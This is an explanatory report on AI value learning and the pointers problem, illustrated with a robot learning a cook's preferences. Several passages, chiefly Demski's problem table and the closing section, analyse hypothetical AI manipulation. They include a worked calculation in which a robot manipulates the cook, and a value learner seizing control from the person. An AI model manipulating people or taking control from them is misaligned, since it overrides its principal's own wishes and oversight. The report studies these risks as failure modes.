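Scientists' usual preference for simple explanations may not rule out the perverse pair, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any such program can be extended to compute the policy by applying the planner to the goal, and a few more instructions then turn the policy into the faultless pair. If the shortest program for any pair is 1,000,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 100 bits, the faultless pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The perverse pair is similarly close in length to the sensible one.

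They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to record how biased each of the person's choices is. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for things, and a sensible pair would have to include details such as this effect, called anchoring, seeming to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them, so the sensible pair may need information that isn't in the behaviour.

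Armstrong and Mindermann call this last part a conjecture, and it is weaker than their proofs. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is any program that reproduces a person's behaviour. If the shortest such program works by representing soft lentils and then planning imperfectly, the faultless pair would have to contain that program and add its own instructions. A preference for simplicity would then favour the sensible pair, perhaps strongly, because the usual rule halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable.

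But nobody has shown that the cook's brain contains a separate goal and planner, and using a different programming language could shift the comparison by 20 bits in either direction. The robot's success in making dinner should not depend on this comparison.

### Assumptions about how people choose

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality, which nobody can learn from observation alone. One is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the perverse pair, in which the cook wants hard lentils but is terrible at producing them. Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness relies on much the same assumption, because it favours goals that a random policy would rarely serve as well as the person does.

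Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes more than this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the usual assumption that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to take better actions, then also allows behaviour that a nearby reward would explain. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a learner with the wrong model of how a person chooses still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's. For example, a learner that assumed the cook was nearly rational would infer from the salt in every pot that the cook likes very salty soup.

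Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad squares. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some could see only nearby rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned, either by giving it the true rewards for some tasks or by assuming that the agents were close to optimal.

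Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning. A better network might reverse that result, but it would still need either the supplied rewards or the assumption of near-optimality. With neither, it could still learn the perverse pair.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards, using tasks with known rewards. For example, the kitchen robot's designers could ask the cook to make a lightly salted soup and study any mistakes. They would know the cook's goal, provided that the cook was trying to do as they asked.

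A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of how they value two nearby rewards, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the reward they prefer. Only the optimist's choice reveals which reward matters more to them.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, an AI learns from a few labelled examples of preferences and biases how to interpret psychology papers and fiction, and then learns the rest from those. In the pessimistic case, the brain uses much of the same machinery for biases and preferences, so the AI can't use the examples to tell them apart. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very similar to a matter of taste. A reader suggested comparing what people do with what they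 approve of, since many biases affect the two differently. If the cook disapproves of a video of somebody else salting salty stock, that's good evidence that the cook's own salting is a mistake.

Another option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but her calculations differ, so somebody who could read them would know what she wanted. They would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour. The robot's designers would therefore have to solve the labelling problem again for the cook's brain.

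### Values that never show up in behaviour

Even an AI that interpreted every action correctly would have only a limited sample of the person's actions. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show this by running away from one, so an AI would have to predict it. He calls this the value generalization problem, and it gets worse as an AI becomes able to affect more things.

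His solution starts from the fact that people want many things only because of what those things lead to. Somebody gets a flu vaccine to avoid the flu. If we know that they want to avoid the flu and believe the vaccine works, we can infer that they value the vaccine, even if we've never seen them get one. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake. The impact on $x_i$ is how much better the person expects things to go, as far as $x_i$ is concerned, if $o$ happens than if it doesn't.

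Suppose soft lentils are worth 10 to the cook and hard ones 0, and the cook thinks soaking raises the chance of soft lentils from 0.1 to 0.9. Soaking has no value for its own sake, so it is worth $10\times0.9-10\times0.1=8$. If the cook has never seen a pressure cooker but would expect one to raise the chance to 0.95, using one is worth 8.5 by the same formula. A learner that stored only "soaking is worth 8" couldn't predict the value of using a pressure cooker, and might soak lentils that don't need it.

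De Font-Reaulx's formula explains only the values that depend on other values, so it doesn't justify his conclusion that human values aren't irreducibly complex. The formula takes $r(o)$ as given, and a person may value a great many things for their own sake. His account shows how a robot could infer much more from each value it has learned correctly. He leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when somebody smokes because they think it's harmless.

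The formula uses the cook's own probabilities, so the robot has to know how the cook thinks the world works and which things in it the cook has in mind.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

John Wentworth imagines an AI that learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. Two of the worlds are the same except that in one, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person would strongly prefer the world without the genocide, but they probably won't notice the difference in the pictures unless the AI already knows to point it out, so they'll rank the two worlds about equally. If some pictures show mass graves in a news report and the person ranks them low, the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

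The obvious correction is to have the AI pursue what the person cares about rather than what the person believes has happened. But Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the things a person cares about are latent variables in the person's own world model. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. An AI with a different model may have no matching variables. Some of the person's variables may also match nothing in the world, such as the happiness of ghosts.

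Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model makes the same mistaken predictions as the person, but the person's values may be undefined in the AI's own model.

This problem arises even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose their utility is a sum, $\sum_i f_i(X_i)$, where each $X_i$ is a latent variable such as the happiness of one stranger. When a choice affects only $X_3$, the person only needs to work out $f_3(X_3)$ to compare the options. Their choices therefore provide no evidence of how much they value the happiness of people they can't affect. The person's beliefs also can't be fully inferred from their behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's world model as only partly identifiable from its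 behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible in new situations given that uncertainty.

### How this differs from finding the person's actions

The pointer $g$ has to pick out events, such as the cook pouring water into a bowl. The robot's model has to track the pouring somehow to predict where the water goes. Wentworth's problem requires a pointer that carries a concept from the cook's model to the robot's. The cook might want the lentils to be "wholesome", while the robot's model has variables for protein, bacteria and pesticides but none for wholesomeness. Even from a perfect record of what the cook bought and cooked, the robot couldn't tell which combination of these variables to aim for, or whether any combination would match the cook's concept.

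The translator in the diamond example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* has to solve the same problem. When the cook's concept is a natural latent, a translation exists, but somebody still has to find it. There may be no good translation for "wholesome", which could combine nutrition, tradition and the look of the packet.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy pointed out that people learn, so they don't have one fixed world model. In Kosoy's version, a person's values refer to a loose basic model that many detailed theories could fill in. Each theory comes with a map from its states to the basic ones, and the person values a detailed state according to the basic state it maps to. A cook who learns about bacteria can therefore still care about wholesome food. This explains how someone can revise their beliefs without losing their values, but only when the new theory fits the basic model.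 The designers would also have to find that basic model in the person.

### Separating the related problems

Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who thought readers were confusing several problems. Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021), distinguishes the five below. The kitchen examples are new to this report.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Amplified values: people can't evaluate options well enough for an AI to optimise their verdicts | The cook approves a menu without noticing that it will make a guest ill |
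| Compressed pointers: a short specification has to lead the AI to a large and complicated set of values | The designers need a training rule that means "learn what the cook wants" |
| Identifiability: the data fit many different values | The cook may salt every pot from taste or from habit |
| Ontology mismatch: the AI's model lacks the person's concepts | The robot has no variable for "wholesome" |
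| Wireheading and manipulation: the AI gains by changing what it is supposed to learn | The robot persuades the cook to like whatever is easiest to make |

Wentworth was writing mostly about ontology mismatch and partly about the problem of amplified values. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, a robot with a perfect translation of "wholesome" might still persuade the cook to stop caring about wholesomeness.

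Demski's example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it's a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that modelled every symptom might have no variable for depression. It should be able to help more than an AI that treated depression as one condition, but it could also adopt the wrong goal and convince people they had been cured.

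Demski suggests asking whether, by the person's own standards, the AI's estimates track the truth about what the person cares about, rather than looking for the most faithful translation. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are better than you can yourself, even if you couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. This approach handles bad translations better, because a person can decide that nothing in the AI's model tracks what they meant. But the person must judge whether the AI deserves their trust, and a manipulative AI could exploit that.

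A reader of Demski's post wasn't much worried by the ghost example, because most people who believe in ghosts also care about their families and would go on protecting them after learning that ghosts don't exist. That seems right. Demski would reply with the case of someone whose ideas about honesty and family all depend on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts, and who wouldn't trust their own first reaction to the news. Even if an AI predicted that reaction perfectly, the prediction wouldn't settle whether the AI should act on it.

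### De Blanc's corridor

An AI can also lose track of its goal when its own model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. This change in the concepts a model uses is called an ontology shift. After it, a goal defined in the old concepts may refer to nothing or to the wrong thing.

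His solution is to build a map $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old ones. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it maps to. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U\circ\phi$ (apply $\phi$, then $U$). The map can be probabilistic and spread a new state over several old ones.

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a map $\psi$ in the other direction. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it needn't be a true inverse.) The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the answer back. If $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the old and new models' predictions for action $x$, the aim is

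$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x$$

and similarly in reverse. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer searches for the maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs of the search give these results, to which the last column adds a second goal for comparison:

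| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly, since the agent should still go to the right-hand end. The goal of standing in cell 2 becomes partly ambiguous. The translated predictions are also poor in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new cell 2 takes the agent to new cell 3, but the prediction made through the old model gives this only a 28% chance.

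De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It works only for models with finitely many states, and only if the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The last condition matters because both models use the same signals for "move right" and "I see the right-hand end", and these signals link the new cells to the old ones. The cook and the robot share no such signals, because the cook has eyes and hands while the robot has a camera and a metal arm. Using de Blanc's method on Wentworth's problem would require some other grounding signal.

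The search also returns a map even when every possible map is bad. Designers could at least measure the remaining mismatch and have the robot ask for help when it is large.

### When the model no longer contains persons

A pointer to the person's action can fail in the same way. Suppose $g$ uses a variable that represents "the cook decides to pour", and the robot then learns to predict the kitchen better by modelling activity in the cook's brain and muscles. The robot may stop using the old variable or use it to represent something else, as it could with the programmer's "infinite series" variable. If so, $g$ will miss the cook's actions or detect something else.

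A map from the neural processes to the old variable could fix this when the two models draw the same distinctions, as they probably do for pouring water. But the old model might represent salting the soup as one decision, while the new one represents it as a gradual build-up of activity in several processes, some of which continue after the cook has stopped paying attention. Asking whether that counts as deliberate is like asking which old cell the middle of the corridor corresponds to. Predictive accuracy doesn't settle the question, because both models may predict equally well that the cook will add salt.

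Labelled clips would help because they don't depend on the robot's concepts. A clip of the cook pouring water still shows the same action after the model changes, so the designers can train a new $g$ on it. They would need new labels for cases that the old model treated alike and the new one separates. A keyboard would also keep working after the change, since each key still sends the same signal.

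The shift happens only in the robot. The cook still thinks in terms of people who make decisions, and may care about being treated as a person. So a robot that has dropped the concept of a person has to translate the cook's values as well as repair its pointer to the cook's actions.

### Approaches that need less

Designers could avoid some of this work by having the robot imitate or obey the cook instead of learning what the cook values. Each approach still has to locate something:

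| Approach | What the designers have to locate |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The person's actions, in a form that the AI can carry out |
| Obedience | Whose commands count, which signals are commands, and what the commands refer to |
| Approval of policies | The person's informed approval, free from manipulation |
| Value learning | The person's actions, the difference between their goals and their errors, and a counterpart for each thing they care about |

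Imitation needs the least, because the sensible, faultless and perverse pairs all predict the same behaviour and an imitator doesn't have to choose between them. Wentworth says the pointers problem doesn't apply to pure imitation of humans. But an imitator also copies the person's mistakes, such as salting stock that is already salty. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually prefer to learn a reward when an AI has to outperform people or work in a new environment. Quantilised imitation can improve on the person, but it has to score the person's possible actions, so someone again has to decide what to score.

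*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the environments it was learned from differ enough in how actions change them. This helps with a new kitchen, but a mistake about how the cook plans could still produce the wrong reward.

To obey the command "soak the lentils", a robot needs to know what lentils are, what counts as soaking, and that the voice belongs to the cook and not to the radio. Its designers may find these concepts easier to locate than "wholesome", because people can point to lentils and check whether they were soaked. The robot doesn't need to know why the cook wants them soaked, but it will also obey commands that the cook would regret.

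A value learner can avoid obeying bad commands, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Even when the person is rational, uncertainty about their values can give a robot reason to manipulate them. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the cook's ordinary goal is the right one, and respecting that goal is worth 10. Manipulating the cook into wanting something very easy to provide would be worth only 2 by the ordinary goal. But the robot gives a 1% chance that whatever the cook ends up wanting is what counts, and by that standard the manipulation is worth 1,000. The expected value of manipulation is $0.99\times2+0.01\times1000=11.98$, which is more than 10, so the robot manipulates the cook.

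Under Demski's "policy approval", the AI follows a policy that people expect to have good results. This requires less of the designers than value learning does, because nobody has to match the AI's variables to people's. The cook could approve "soak the lentils each evening and throw away anything that smells bad" without the robot having any concept of wholesome food. The cook would find it much harder to judge a policy for running every kitchen in a city, and a robot that wrote its own description of the policy could leave out whatever the cook would object to.
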